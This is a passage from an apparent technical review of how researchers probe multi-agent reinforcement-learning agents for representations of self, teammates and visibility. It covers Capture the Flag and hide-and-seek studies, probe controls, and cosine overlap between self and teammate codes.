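The network's design accounts for part of the separation. The module receives the agent's state and the partner's state as separate inputs, and training penalises errors in predicting each. A unit can therefore become selective for the partner by passing on the partner's input. The units for self and partner also emerged in parallel during training, whereas agents in Capture the Flag acquired knowledge of their teammate's situation relatively late. There is less reason for one set of units to develop later than the other when the network receives both states directly and is trained on both predictions from the start.

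### Why a selective neuron doesn't rule out a distributed code

A network can encode a status in one neuron and across many others at the same time. For example, suppose a network has 100 independent units, each slightly more active when the teammate holds the flag, by 0.3 of its standard deviation. If the activations follow a bell curve, a single unit has an AUC of 58%, barely better than guessing, while the sum of all 100 has an AUC of 98%. If the network also has one highly selective neuron, the one-split test will find that neuron and miss the 100 others, even though together they contain almost the same information.

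A researcher can check whether other neurons duplicate the selective neuron's information by removing that neuron from the probe's input and retraining the probe. If the AUC falls from 99% to 60%, nearly all the linearly readable information was in that neuron. If it falls only to 98%, the rest of the hidden state contains the information too. Duplication is quite likely in a recurrent network, because a neuron's activity can spread to other units at the next step.

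A network can distinguish between players even if a search finds no neuron selective for one of them. For example, a pattern across 20 units can separate self from teammate when none of the 20 is selective. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes how researchers moved beyond individual neurons because a network's representations may not line up with them.

One popular method for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that translates the hidden state h into a longer list of features z, most of them zero at any moment, and then tries to reconstruct h from z. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to agents playing the Game of Hidden Rules, a puzzle about sorting shapes into buckets. Its researchers graded each feature by its precision, the probability that a concept applies when the feature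 is active:

Prec(j, c) = P(c = 1 | zⱼ > 0)

A feature that fires only once has perfect precision if that firing is correct, so they also measured how many of the relevant decisions the precise features covered together, which serves as recall. The same two measures would work for a concept such as "my teammate holds the flag", and a researcher could fill in the role table for features as well as neurons.

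*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that sparse features are not a unique way of dividing up a network's activity. Two autoencoders trained on the same hidden states could both reconstruct the activity well, even if one has a feature for "my teammate holds the flag" and the other has features for "someone on my team holds the flag" and "I hold the flag". A "teammate" feature is therefore better evidence if it appears in several autoencoders with different sizes and random starting points.

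*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied language models trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, using sparse features from a separate language model that processed transcripts of the games. These features can reveal how the players' behaviour changed during training, but a feature for "ally" in the separate model would not show that a player's own network has one.

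Other researchers look for subspaces, or groups of directions in a network's activity, instead of single neurons. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, divided the brain activity of interacting mice into a part that varied together across the two animals and a part unique to each. They extended the approach to AI agents and found that shared dynamics emerged as the agents began to interact socially. Unlike the activity of a neuron that tracks one player, activity in the mice's shared subspace arose from the behaviour of both self and other, so finding such a subspace doesn't show that a network represents the two separately.

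*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found a clearer separation in transformers trained to predict data from several interacting agents. The transformers tracked each agent in its own linear subspace, without needing a dedicated neuron. Representing every combination of states for four agents with five possible states each takes 5⁴ − 1 = 624 independent probabilities, while tracking the agents separately takes only 4 × (5 − 1) = 16. This saving favors separating players even when no reward depends on it. But these transformers only predict the agents and control none of them, so their subspaces distinguish the agents from one another, but none represents "self".

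## Checking what the game and the network design already supply

When a probe or a selective neuron distinguishes an agent from its teammate, training may have contributed little to the distinction. The game may mark the agent's own status in the input, or the network may have separate routes for the agent and everyone else, as in Fang and colleagues' maze study. Such a distinction is real but weak evidence that the agent learned to tell the players apart.

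### What the Capture the Flag agent receives

The image the agent's network receives includes the on-screen display of the player's own status. If the same few pixels change whenever the agent picks up a flag, a weighted sum of those pixels is enough to detect "I hold the flag", and even a network with random weights may pass on much of the signal. The display may also show more than whether the agent holds a flag, since the opponent-flag neuron became sensitive to the display once the team's flag was back at base.

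The first-person camera also separates the agent from other players, because it shows the game from the agent's position and any figure in view is another player. A unit that detects "a figure carrying a flag" will therefore never respond when the agent itself carries the flag. It would appear to distinguish self from others, although it only recognises a shape.

The reward is a less obvious source of help. Jaderberg and colleagues list 13 game events that can earn reward. Seven concern the agent ("I picked up the flag"), three concern its teammate and three concern the opponents as a group. The agents did not observe these events directly. However, the network's input at each step includes the previous reward, which comes from a table with one value per event. These are Quake's default points for the three events that have a version for every role:

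| Event | I | Teammate | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured the flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picked up the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returned the flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other four events concern tagging. The agent earns 2 points for tagging an opponent who has the flag and 1 for tagging one who doesn't, and it loses nothing when an opponent tags it. A reward of 5 therefore means that the teammate has just scored, and a reward of 1, 2 or 6 means that the agent itself did something.

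The main FTW agents each had their own table of rewards, which population training adjusted. Suppose one agent's table gives 0.8 for its own flag pick-up and 0.5 for its teammate's. The network then receives a reward of 0.5 just after the teammate takes the flag, even if the teammate is at the other end of the map. The reward lasts only one step, so the network still has to store it, but the teammate neuron could be recording that reward rather than anything the agent saw. Quake's default points give nothing for a teammate's pick-up, so the self-play agent lacked this cue, which may be one reason its hidden states were less clearly organized by flag possession.

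### Inside the hide-and-seek network

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents don't have to find the players in an image, because the game supplies a list of objects with their positions and velocities. Baker and colleagues describe a policy network that processes this list in five steps:

1. The agent's own position, orientation and velocity form a vector, x_self. The network adds readings from 30 range sensors spaced evenly around the agent.
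2. The network joins x_self to the data for each other player, box and ramp, and converts each combination into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. All boxes go through the same weights, and so do all the other players. The result is one embedding for "self" and one for each remaining agent.
3. A self-attention layer lets each embedding take in information from the others. The network masks anything that the agent can't see.
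4. The network averages the embeddings into one vector and attaches x_self to it again.
5. The combined vector passes through an ordinary layer and then a recurrent layer with 256 units, whose output determines how the agent moves and whether it grabs or locks an object.

Step 4 gives the agent's own data a separate route to the recurrent layer, while every other player's data arrive as part of an average. A full game with three hiders, three seekers, nine boxes and two ramps has 16 objects besides the agent. If all of them are in view, a teammate's embedding makes up only about a sixteenth of the average. We should therefore expect a probe to read the agent's own speed more easily than its teammate's, even in an untrained network.

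The input also includes every agent's team, including the agent's own, so the network can tell teammates from opponents by checking whether two labels match. Suppose the label is 0 for hiders and 1 for seekers, and all four combinations of two labels are equally common. Another player is a teammate if the labels are both 0 or both 1. No weighted sum of the labels ranks both of these cases above the two mismatches, so a linear probe on the raw labels always has an AUC of 50%. But a layer of random units can make the match linearly readable. A researcher who compared the trained network only with its raw input would therefore attribute to training a distinction that random weights can produce.

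It also matters which network the researcher probes. The policy network works only from the agent's own observations. During training, each agent also has a second network, called a critic, which predicts future reward from the full state of the game, including players the agent can't see. A probe on the critic could locate a hidden seeker even if the critic had no memory, because the seeker's position is in its input.

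Baker and colleagues did not search for neurons selective for a player or probe whether the network encodes each player as self, teammate or opponent. Their study therefore provides no direct evidence about how its agents represent the players. The next section covers a separate study of hiding agents that does provide such evidence.

In their one test of a frozen policy, the researchers kept the agent in place while six boxes moved left or right and disappeared behind walls. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the agent's hidden state how many boxes had gone left. The hide-and-seek agent did slightly worse than an agent trained by curiosity, which earned a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a state it had visited N times. Hide-and-seek agents from the first stage of strategy, when they could only run and chase, had done much better than all the baselines. Agents from later stages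 lost this ability, so better play doesn't always come with a more informative hidden state.

In the other four tests, the researchers let the policy continue learning, so an agent could succeed because of new training rather than information it already had. One of these tests required the agent to find a box, lock it and return to its own starting point. Agents from the sixth stage of strategy did 20% better than those from the first, which suggests that training improved their memory for at least one fact about themselves. But none of the five tests included another player, and the researchers filled the inputs for other hiders with zeros.

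### Shared weights and identity labels

Because the hide-and-seek agents share weights, any two with the same observation and hidden state have the same action probabilities. This is a problem if two hiders should each fetch a different box, but both receive the same bird's-eye map with nothing to mark which hider is which. If the policy picks the left box with probability p, the hiders choose different boxes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50% (when p = 0.5). An identity label solves the problem, because the policy can send hider 1 to the left and hider 2 to the right every time. A self-centred view usually solves it too, because each hider can go to the box nearest itself.

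Each hide-and-seek agent observes the game from its own position and has a label for its role, hider or seeker. The label lets agents with the same weights behave differently, so that hiders run away and seekers give chase. Observing from their own positions helps hiders divide up work, and Baker and colleagues observed that they often brought separate boxes to the place where they were building a shelter. When hiders learned to lock boxes before the seekers could move, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

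The format of the input also determines how much the network has to learn about itself. Here are three ways in which a game might report who holds a flag:

| What the network receives | How "I hold the flag" follows from it |
|---|---|
| A list with the agent first and the others after it | It is the first entry |
| A list in a fixed order, plus the agent's identity number | It is the entry that matches the number |
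| A list in a fixed order, with no identity number | It doesn't follow from a single observation |

With the self-centred list, a linear probe on the input has an AUC of 100% for "I hold the flag", so finding the same thing in the hidden state means very little. With a fixed list, the network has to combine the identity number with the list:

I hold the flag = e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + … + eₙfₙ

Here eₖ is 1 if the agent is player k and 0 otherwise, and fₖ is 1 if player k has the flag. The network has to multiply inputs, which a linear probe on the input can't do. A probe that performs well on the hidden state would therefore be somewhat better evidence of computation inside the network, though random layers can also approximate products. A probe for "I am player 2" would be no evidence of this, because the input already contains the player label.

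The hide-and-seek network does not number the players, and the order of the other players does not affect its output, so it can work with teams of a new size. Baker and colleagues trained it with one to three hiders, and its reward declined only gradually when they added a fourth, fifth and sixth.

### Games that don't mark the player

With the unlabelled list, an agent can still find itself by acting and watching which player responds. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues built simple video games that players could play well only by working out which of several candidates they were. The 124 human players were nearly optimal, whereas well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms that excel at much more complex games were far from it.

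Suppose a player controls one of four figures on a screen, and the other three are decoys that move up, down, left or right at random. The player presses "up" and rules out every figure that went another way. On average, 0.75 decoys remain after one press, 0.19 after two and 0.05 after three. This simple method requires the player to remember which figures it hasn't ruled out and which key it pressed.

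Most video games don't require an agent to work out which figure it controls, which may be why algorithms that master them do badly when they have to. If the player's figure is always green, an algorithm can learn to steer the green figure without checking that it controls it. A probe would find a clear signal for "my figure is near the exit", but the signal would track the green figure whether or not the agent controlled it. De Freitas and colleagues tested particular algorithms, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't produce self-finding. An agent trained on games in which its figure kept changing would have a reason to learn it.

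A designer can also build in a step that detects which figure the agent controls. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) describes a system that does this before it works out how to move and what the other objects do. A "self" signal found in that system would come from the design.

Recent language models can sometimes work out which object they control without a dedicated step for doing so. *Reason to Play* (2026) includes a run in which DeepSeek V3.2 played a game with a prompt that listed the available actions but explained none of the rules. The model considered whether it might be the green object or the dark blue one, then chose "up". The dark blue object moved from (6, 9) to (6, 8), and the model concluded that it controlled that object. This is a single run, and one matching move could be a coincidence. The model also reasoned in text, so the example doesn't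 show how a game-playing network would store the answer in a hidden state.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) tested whether agents built on vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use a mirror to identify themselves. Some could, but the ability was fragile and varied a lot between models. It was strongest with a clear mirror and weaker when the test removed the mirror, added misleading text, made it harder to tell self from other, or blocked part of the view.

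### Using an action without recording it

An agent can find itself by moving only if it connects what it sees with what it just did. Ye (2026) studied this connection in *From Prediction to Self*, using a small recurrent network with no game, reward or other players. The network predicts four noisy wave signals, and its action a adds 2a to one of them, so the network itself causes some of the changes in that signal.

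Ye compared a network whose actions depended on its hidden state with a control network that received random noise with similar statistics instead of actions. When Ye disconnected the actions from the signal, the first network recovered to 74.8% of its normal prediction accuracy and the control recovered to 57.2%. Ye takes this as evidence that the first network had implicitly separated its own effects from other changes.

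A second experiment tested whether a probe could tell from the hidden state that the network had recently acted. The actions came in bursts, and a linear probe had to detect them from the hidden state during the 50 steps after each burst. It recognised only 12.3% of those moments, even though Ye had added a training objective that pushed the hidden state to encode them. Making the actions stronger raised the figure by 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex probe recognised only 1.4%. Ye calls this an encoding gap, meaning that the network can compensate for its actions in its predictions without storing that it acted.

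Recall rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network one more input, a running trace of its own actions:

τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t−1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

Ye argues that a network needs a dedicated input like this to form an explicit representation of its own actions. But the trace is already a record of recent actions. It shrinks by 5% per step after a burst ends, so about 8% of it remains after 50 steps, and it is close to zero in a long quiet period. The network may have done little more than pass it on. A probe on the trace alone would show how much of the 56.5% the trace accounts for.

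The trace made almost no difference to prediction. Ye compared the error of a predictor that received the current action, Err_self, with that of one that didn't, Err_world, and defined the difference as agency gain:

agency gain = Err_world − Err_self

Receiving the action cut the error by 80.7% when the network had the trace and by 81.1% when it didn't. This supports the idea that using an action and keeping a readable record of it are separate abilities, although Ye supplied the action to the predictor directly.

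Another of Ye's results is harder to explain by the input. Ye trained a causal network, whose actions affected what it had to predict, and a control to encode "acting now", until probes reached 95.3% accuracy on the first and 91.9% on the second. Ye then removed the training objective, froze the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the causal network but fell to 53.9% in the control. Ye concludes that a network maintains a self-representation only when that representation is useful for prediction.

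The evidence for the encoding gap is limited. Ye measured compensation in a network that generated its own actions but measured the missing record with random actions, so the two halves of the finding come from different set-ups. Most of the results also come from a single training run, and recall alone doesn't show how often the probe gave false alarms in quiet periods.

The experiments also concern separating self from world, which is easier than separating self from other. When Ye added a second agent that acted on the same signal, the network detected fewer than 3% of the moments after the other agent's actions. The gap may not appear in Capture the Flag, because the FTW network receives the agent's previous action as input at every step. If a probe on that network could read that action, the input would be the first explanation to check.

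### Controls for the input and the architecture

An untrained network is the natural first control, and Baker and colleagues used one in their box-counting test. The untrained network should receive observations recorded from the trained agent's matches. If it plays its own matches, it will wander and rarely observe anyone carrying a flag, so a difference in scores could come from the matches instead of the networks. Several sets of random weights are better than one, because some will preserve a given signal better than others.

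A probe trained on the input alone shows what can be read directly from the game. For the FTW agent, the input should include the previous action and reward as well as the image. The researcher should also try including the last few seconds of input, because a reward that identifies the teammate lasts for only one step. A small non-linear probe helps because a linear one would miss simple combinations such as matching team labels. If the input probe does as well as one trained on the hidden state, the agent may still use the information, but the result gives no evidence that the agent had to infer it.

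Masking the display tests how far the network depends on it. The researcher covers the display from the start of the match, because otherwise the hidden state could retain what the display showed earlier. The original probe, applied without refitting, shows whether the network still encodes the information in the same way, and a refitted probe shows whether the information is available in any form. A blank patch may disrupt the network simply because training never included one. The researcher can instead paste in the display from another moment of play, or avoid the problem altogether by retraining the agent without a display. The previous reward can be tested in the same way by setting it to zero.

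The following invented AUCs show why it helps to run these controls together:

| Feature | Input alone | Untrained network | Trained network | Trained network, display masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I hold the flag | 98% | 96% | 99% | 71% |
| My teammate holds the flag | 62% | 66% | 90% | 89% |

The trained network scores higher for its own status than for its teammate, but almost all of that score was available from the input, and it drops sharply without the display. The teammate score is much better evidence of learning because it is 24 points above the untrained network's and hardly changes when the display disappears.

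Swapping colours tests whether a code follows a player's role or appearance. The researcher swaps red and blue throughout a recorded match, including on the bases and the display. Every player keeps the same role, so a probe for "my teammate holds the flag" should work as well as before if the code follows role. Jaderberg and colleagues used a similar idea during training when they rotated their indoor maps at random so that agents could not navigate by the sky.

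If the researcher recolours only the teammate, the teammate now looks like an opponent, because colour marks a player's team in this game. A network that represents roles correctly should therefore change its response. Before making any swap, the researcher has to decide whether it changes a player's role or only a detail that happened to go with that role.

The same applies to labels. Changing a hide-and-seek agent's label from hider to seeker changes its role, so its codes for teammate and opponent should swap. Swapping two teammates' identity numbers everywhere they appear in the input changes nothing that matters to the game. Suppose a probe for "my teammate holds the flag" has an AUC of 95% before the identity swap. If the AUC stays near 95%, the code follows the role. If it falls to 50%, the swap has destroyed the signal. If it falls to 5%, the signal is intact but reversed, which means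 the network was tracking the number.

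## Testing whether a hiding agent registers that it can be seen

A player in hide-and-seek needs to know whether the seeker can see it, and its own view doesn't directly show this. OpenAI's researchers did not probe their hide-and-seek agents for this information. The same year, in *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) at Columbia University trained a hider by reinforcement learning in a simpler game and tested whether its network encoded whether the seeker could see it.

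### The game and the two probes

The game has one hider and one seeker in a square simulated room with obstacles. Each player has a first-person view 120 degrees wide. They start at random positions, facing each other, sometimes with an obstacle between them. The seeker follows a script instead of learning. It moves towards the hider if it can see it. Otherwise, it goes to the hider's last known position and then tours a fixed series of points around the room. The game ends when the two collide or after 1,000 steps.

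The hider earns 0.001 for every step it survives and loses 1 when the seeker catches it. Its network uses the current image to choose one of five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or stand still. The network has no memory, which Chen and colleagues blame for many of the hider's defeats.

After training, the researchers fitted two logistic regression probes to the activity of the network's middle layers. One predicts whether the seeker is in the hider's view, and the other predicts whether the seeker can see the hider. The labels came from the game engine.

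### Why being seen is harder to detect than seeing

A network can tell whether the seeker is in view just by recognising the seeker in the image. But whether the seeker can see the hider is a fact about the hider that depends on where the seeker is and which way it is facing.

Psychologists would class the hider's task as Level 1 perspective-taking, which is judging whether someone can see a thing, and Level 2 is judging how it looks to them. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) says that people make Level 1 judgements quickly, using fairly simple line-of-sight computations, while Level 2 judgements take effort. The hider therefore faces the easier problem, but a single image often doesn't show whether the hider can be seen.

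The seeker sees the hider if nothing blocks the line between them and the hider is inside the seeker's 120-degree cone. An obstacle that blocks one player's line of sight generally blocks the other's too. This gives three cases:

- **The seeker is in the hider's view.** The line is clear, so the answer depends on which way the seeker is facing, which the image may show.
- **An obstacle hides the seeker.** The seeker can't see the hider.
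- **The seeker is outside the hider's cone, for example behind its back.** The seeker may or may not see the hider, and the image contains no trace of it.

A hider with memory could infer that a seeker it saw a second ago is now behind it. Without memory, the network can only guess from the scenery. For example, a wall directly ahead may mean that the hider has reached cover.

### Results for seven training variants

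Chen and colleagues trained seven hiders, each from scratch. The basic hider moves at 2 units per second and the seeker at 1.5. A slower hider moves at 1, and a faster one can accelerate. An unpredictable seeker visits random places until it spots the hider, and one variant also has a random number of obstacles at random positions.

Two hiders gained an extra 0.001 reward for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost 0.001 for each step in sight. Combined with the survival reward, this made a step out of sight worth 0.002 and a step in sight worth 0. Their reward contained the same information as the probe's labels, although they never received the labels themselves.

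The table gives the accuracy of each probe on the trained network, with the untrained baseline after the slash. The gain is the trained network's accuracy minus the baseline for "can the seeker see me?", in percentage points.

| Hider | Average steps survived | Is the seeker in view? | Can the seeker see me? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 90.8% / 76.8% | 75.2% / 64.4% | 11 |
| Faster | 526 | 89.7% / 72.9% | 77.9% / 60.2% | 18 |
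| Slower | 73 | 83.5% / 78.3% | 81.1% / 68.9% | 12 |
| Unpredictable seeker | 277 | 96.4% / 77.8% | 94.6% / 64.9% | 30 |
| Unpredictable seeker, random maps | 291 | 95.9% / 79.1% | 95.0% / 71.2% | 24 |
| Rewarded for staying unseen | 236 | 95.8% / 77.5% | 94.9% / 66.2% | 29 |
| Faster, rewarded for staying unseen | 406 | 78.1% / 72.2% | 63.2% / 60.0% | 3 |

All seven trained networks beat their baselines on both questions, and all seven did better on "is the seeker in view?" than on "can the seeker see me?". The three gains of 24 points or more are too large to be noise in the probe, but the 3-point gain is much less certain. The basic hider and the normal-speed hider with the visibility reward played under the same rules except for the reward, which can't affect an untrained network. Their baselines differ by almost 2 points anyway, because of different random weights, different test images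 or both.

These scores are plain accuracies, so they depend on how often the seeker could see the hider, which Chen and colleagues do not report. If the seeker could see the hider in 64% of the test images, the basic hider's baseline would be no better than always answering "yes".

The abstract of the 2020 artificial life conference version of *Visual Hide and Seek* credits the agent with "knowledge of its own visibility". Probe scores alone don't establish this, because a probe could predict visibility from other facts about the game.

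### Does weakness produce better features?

Chen and colleagues also conclude more broadly from the seven hiders that there is a "sweet spot" where moderate weakness forces the network to learn useful features. They argue that a strong hider can survive by simply running away and has little need to understand its surroundings, while a hider that is too weak never learns to survive. As evidence, they plot each hider's survival time against its accuracy on "can the seeker see me?" and fit a parabola, which peaks in the middle.

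The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. A parabola has three adjustable numbers, and there are only seven points, without error bars. A least-squares parabola through the figures in the table explains about 39% of the variation in accuracy. If accuracy were random and unrelated to survival, a parabola would fit seven points at least this well roughly 37% of the time.

The left side of the curve also depends entirely on the slower hider, the only one that survived for fewer than 200 steps. Without it, the data contain no sign that hiders can be too weak to learn good features. Even the slower hider's features weren't especially poor. It had a higher visibility score than the basic and faster hiders, although it avoided capture in only about 1% of its games.

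Those three hiders provide the cleanest test of whether moderate weakness is best, because they differ only in speed. From slowest to fastest, accuracy is 81.1%, 75.2% and 77.9%, and the gains over the untrained baseline are 12, 11 and 18 points. Both measures are lowest in the middle, whereas accuracy should peak somewhere along the range and fall towards the extremes if moderate weakness were best. It is also unclear where "moderate weakness" would fall on this scale, because the stated speeds make the basic hider a third faster than the seeker, but Chen and colleagues later describe the two as equally fast.

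Two of the three hiders with scores near 95% faced an unpredictable seeker, and the third earned a reward for staying unseen. An unpredictable seeker is a harder opponent, so facing one could count as a weakness, but it also makes a memorised escape route less useful and gives the hider more reason to look. The visibility reward gives the network direct feedback on whether the hider can be seen, which is what the probe tests, and it isn't a weakness. Chen and colleagues suggest that these three hiders may have learned to pay more attention to the seeker, which could explain their scores whether or not weakness matters.

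The best evidence for the weakness hypothesis comes from the two hiders that received the visibility reward. The hider with normal speed gained 29 points over its baseline, while the faster one gained only 3. Speed may have let the faster hider collect its rewards without learning much about the seeker. But this compares only two agents, and they also behaved very differently, which may have made one probe's task harder.

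### Separating being seen from seeing

When two players face each other across open ground, each sees the other, and when a wall stands between them, neither does. A probe for "can the seeker see me?" can therefore do well by detecting whether the seeker is in view. Here are 1,000 invented frames in which the two facts usually coincide:

| Invented frames | Seeker can see the hider | Seeker can't see the hider |
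|---|---|---|
| Hider can see the seeker | 420 | 80 |
| Hider can't see the seeker | 80 | 420 |

Suppose network A encodes only whether the seeker is in the hider's view. A probe of A for whether the seeker can see the hider outputs "yes" throughout the top row and "no" throughout the bottom row. The probe is right in 840 frames, or 84%, although the network encodes nothing about what the seeker sees. It is wrong in all 160 frames where only one player sees the other.

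Network B also encodes which way a visible seeker is facing, and its probe is right on 90% of the frames in each cell of the top row. The network has no memory, so the probe outputs "no" whenever the seeker is out of view. The probe is right on 378 + 72 + 420 = 870 frames, or 87%. The two networks' overall scores differ by only 3 points, but on the 160 mismatched frames A scores 0% and B scores 45%.

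The researcher should fit the probe on all frames, then score it on the mismatched ones. A probe fitted only on mismatched frames would be misleading, because in those frames the seeker sees the hider exactly when the hider doesn't see the seeker. The probe could then score 100% on Network A by reversing the signal for whether the hider sees the seeker.

Scoring each row separately is also useful because it holds constant what the hider sees. In the top row, A has a balanced accuracy of 50% and B has 90%. The top row is the fairest test for a hider without memory, because the seeker's direction may reveal the answer. For a recurrent agent, the bottom row would show whether it remembers a seeker that has moved behind it.

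Chen and colleagues counted how often each hider entered each situation over 50,000 steps, though they did not split their probe scores this way. The basic hider tended to turn its back on the seeker and run while the seeker could still see it (the bottom-left cell). The faster hider with the visibility reward often watched the seeker from outside the seeker's view (the top-right cell). These two hiders have the lowest probe scores on "can the seeker see me?".

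Their low scores may therefore reflect harder test images as well as poorer features, if the researchers tested each network on images from its own games, as the differences between the baselines suggest. A fairer comparison would test all seven networks on the same images, with equal numbers from each cell. But harder mismatches can't fully explain the low scores, because the faster, visibility-rewarded hider also scored lowest on "is the seeker in view?", which doesn't depend on the seeker's direction.

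That hider behaved the most like an agent that tracks its own visibility. When neither player could see the other, it was the most likely of the seven to move next into a position where it saw the seeker without being seen. Yet its probe score was barely above the baseline. Information about its visibility may be in a layer that the probe didn't read, or the hider may have learned a simpler rule, such as following the seeker from behind.

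Vision-language models can also substitute their own view for someone else's. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), about 76% of the models' errors on a Level 2 task reproduced the camera's view instead of the other observer's.

### Tests that hide food or objects

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) largely avoids the problem of seeing and being seen with a different design, adapted from a study of chimpanzees to a small grid world. A subordinate agent earns 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent can't see, and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see. The food starts within the subordinate's view in every game, so the subordinate can't tell from seeing it whether the dominant agent sees it too.

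The grid has no obstacles, so the dominant sees everything in the half in front of it. If it faces east, for example, it can see food to its east but not to its west. To tell whether the dominant can see the food, the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and direction with the food's position. The best agent ate the food in 93.4% of the games in which it should have, and avoided it in 99.3% of the rest.

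Labash and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer of the network, starting with the raw input, to predict whether the dominant could see the food. The probes predicted this reliably in three of the four types of agent. Accuracy rose through the network, peaked around the last convolutional layer and the recurrent layer, and fell slightly near the output. The rise suggests that the network computes something that isn't directly readable from the input. Measuring how much of the rise came from training would require a comparison with an untrained network.

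The researchers call this "level 0" perspective-taking, meaning Level 1 behaviour that appears only after extensive training on the same task. Children and chimpanzees pass such tests without that training. The probe also concerns whether food is visible to another agent, so it gives evidence about how an agent tracks another's view but not about how it represents its own visibility.

Hiding an object can require much more planning. *Artificial Agents Learn Flexible Visual Representations by Playing a Hiding Game* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2019) uses a game called cache, in which a hider explores a realistic simulated home and hides an object such as a tomato or a cup. A seeker then has 500 steps to find it. The researchers saw little evidence that standard recurrent networks could do the reasoning needed to take the seeker's perspective, so they built a separate module for it.

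The module first scores every location on the hider's map, then picks the five best and five random ones. For each of these ten locations, it considers three ways the hider might place the object and simulates 50 searches for each, or 1,500 in total. It favours locations where the simulated seeker takes longest. After each game, training adjusts the simulated seeker to imitate the real one's choices and predict at which steps the object would have been visible to it. The hider's perspective-taking therefore comes from a purpose-built module and direct training on what the seeker could see.

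Weihs and colleagues probed their agents' networks, but not for information about what the other player could see. A linear classifier on the hider's recurrent state correctly predicted 68% of the time whether an object was inside or behind a container. Another correctly predicted 89% of the time whether the seeker had seen the hidden object before turning 180 degrees away from it. The second result shows that the seeker remembers something about its own observations.

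The researchers judged perspective-taking by how well the agents played. Their best seeker found 68% of the objects hidden by their best hider but only 37% of those hidden by people, so the hider still had much to learn. Human seekers found about 80% in both cases. These figures depend on every skill the game requires, including exploring and handling objects, so a hider could improve its results without getting better at judging what the seeker sees.

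A later project from the Columbia group also trained perspective-taking directly, this time for small physical robots. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) gave a network the hider's first view and a planned route. They trained it to generate an image of what the seeker would see at a later moment, using the seeker's actual view as the correct answer. A second network used the generated image to predict whether the seeker would catch the hider.

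On 1,000 new simulated examples, this method predicted capture correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a version that drew the hider's own future view. Modelling the seeker evidently helped, though part of the improvement may come from the drawings also showing where the seeker will be. The experiment extends the 2019 game but does not replicate the probe result, because the hider in this experiment learned the seeker's view from examples rather than from the reward for surviving.

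Some agents are told directly whether they can be seen, so they don't have to learn to infer it. The navigation agent in *HAVEN* (2025), for example, receives an indicator of whether an enemy has a line of sight to it. A high score on a probe for whether an enemy can see the agent would therefore be weak evidence of learning.

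## Measuring how far the codes for self and other overlap

A probe or a selective neuron can show that a network distinguishes "I hold the flag" from "my teammate holds the flag", but not how different the two codes are. The network may use nearly the same pattern of activity for both facts, two unrelated patterns, or something in between. Researchers can measure the overlap by comparing how each fact shifts the hidden state. This overlap within one network differs from the activity shared between two interacting players, which Zhang and colleagues measured in mice and AI agents.

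### Overlap as an angle

A response vector, as in Jaderberg and colleagues' analysis, is the average hidden state when a feature is true minus the average when it is false. The overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between their response vectors:

overlap = (r_self · r_mate) / (|r_self| × |r_mate|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. An overlap of 1 means both facts shift the hidden state in the same direction, 0 means the directions are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite.

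Suppose a network has two units. When the agent takes the flag, their activity rises by 3 and 1, so r_self = (3, 1). When the teammate takes it, their activity rises by 1 and 3, so r_mate = (1, 3). The dot product of the two vectors is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, and each vector has length √10, so the overlap is 6/(√10 × √10) = 0.6.

The average of the two vectors is (2, 2), and half the difference between them is (1, −1). Adding these gives the agent's vector, and subtracting the second from the first gives the teammate's. The shared part, (2, 2), is present whichever player has the flag, so it encodes that the team has the flag. The other part changes sign depending on which player has it, so its sign identifies the carrier.

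The shared part has a squared length of 8, and the part that distinguishes the two players has a squared length of 2. Because r_self and r_mate are equally long, the overlap is also (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. An overlap of 0.98 would leave only 1% of the squared length for the distinguishing part, but a probe could still use it to tell the players apart perfectly if there were little noise. A high overlap therefore doesn't show that the network confuses the two players.

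The cosine also depends on the scale of each unit. If a third unit rises by 10 whenever anyone on the team has the flag, the vectors become (3, 1, 10) and (1, 3, 10), and the overlap jumps to 106/110, or 0.96. Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation stops one very active unit from dominating the result.

Noise, by contrast, lowers the measured overlap, even between identical codes. To find out by how much, a researcher can divide the moments when the agent carries the flag into two halves, compute a response vector from each, and measure the overlap between the two vectors. If that overlap is only 0.7, an overlap of 0.6 between the agent's codes for itself and its teammate is close to the maximum the noise allows.

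### The need for moments when nobody holds the flag

The example assumes that the average hidden state is (0, 0) when nobody on the team has the flag, and that both vectors start from there. The usual definition of a response vector instead compares the agent's flag-carrying moments with all other moments, including those when the teammate has the flag. Only one player can hold a flag at a time, so each player's flag-carrying moments are included in the other's comparison set, which pushes the two vectors apart.

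Here is the overlap for the same two-unit network under both definitions, if the agent and its teammate carry the flag equally often:

| Share of moments when nobody holds the flag | Overlap, compared with all other moments | Overlap, compared with "nobody holds it" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| 33% | −0.38 | 0.6 |
| 0% | −1 | can't be computed |

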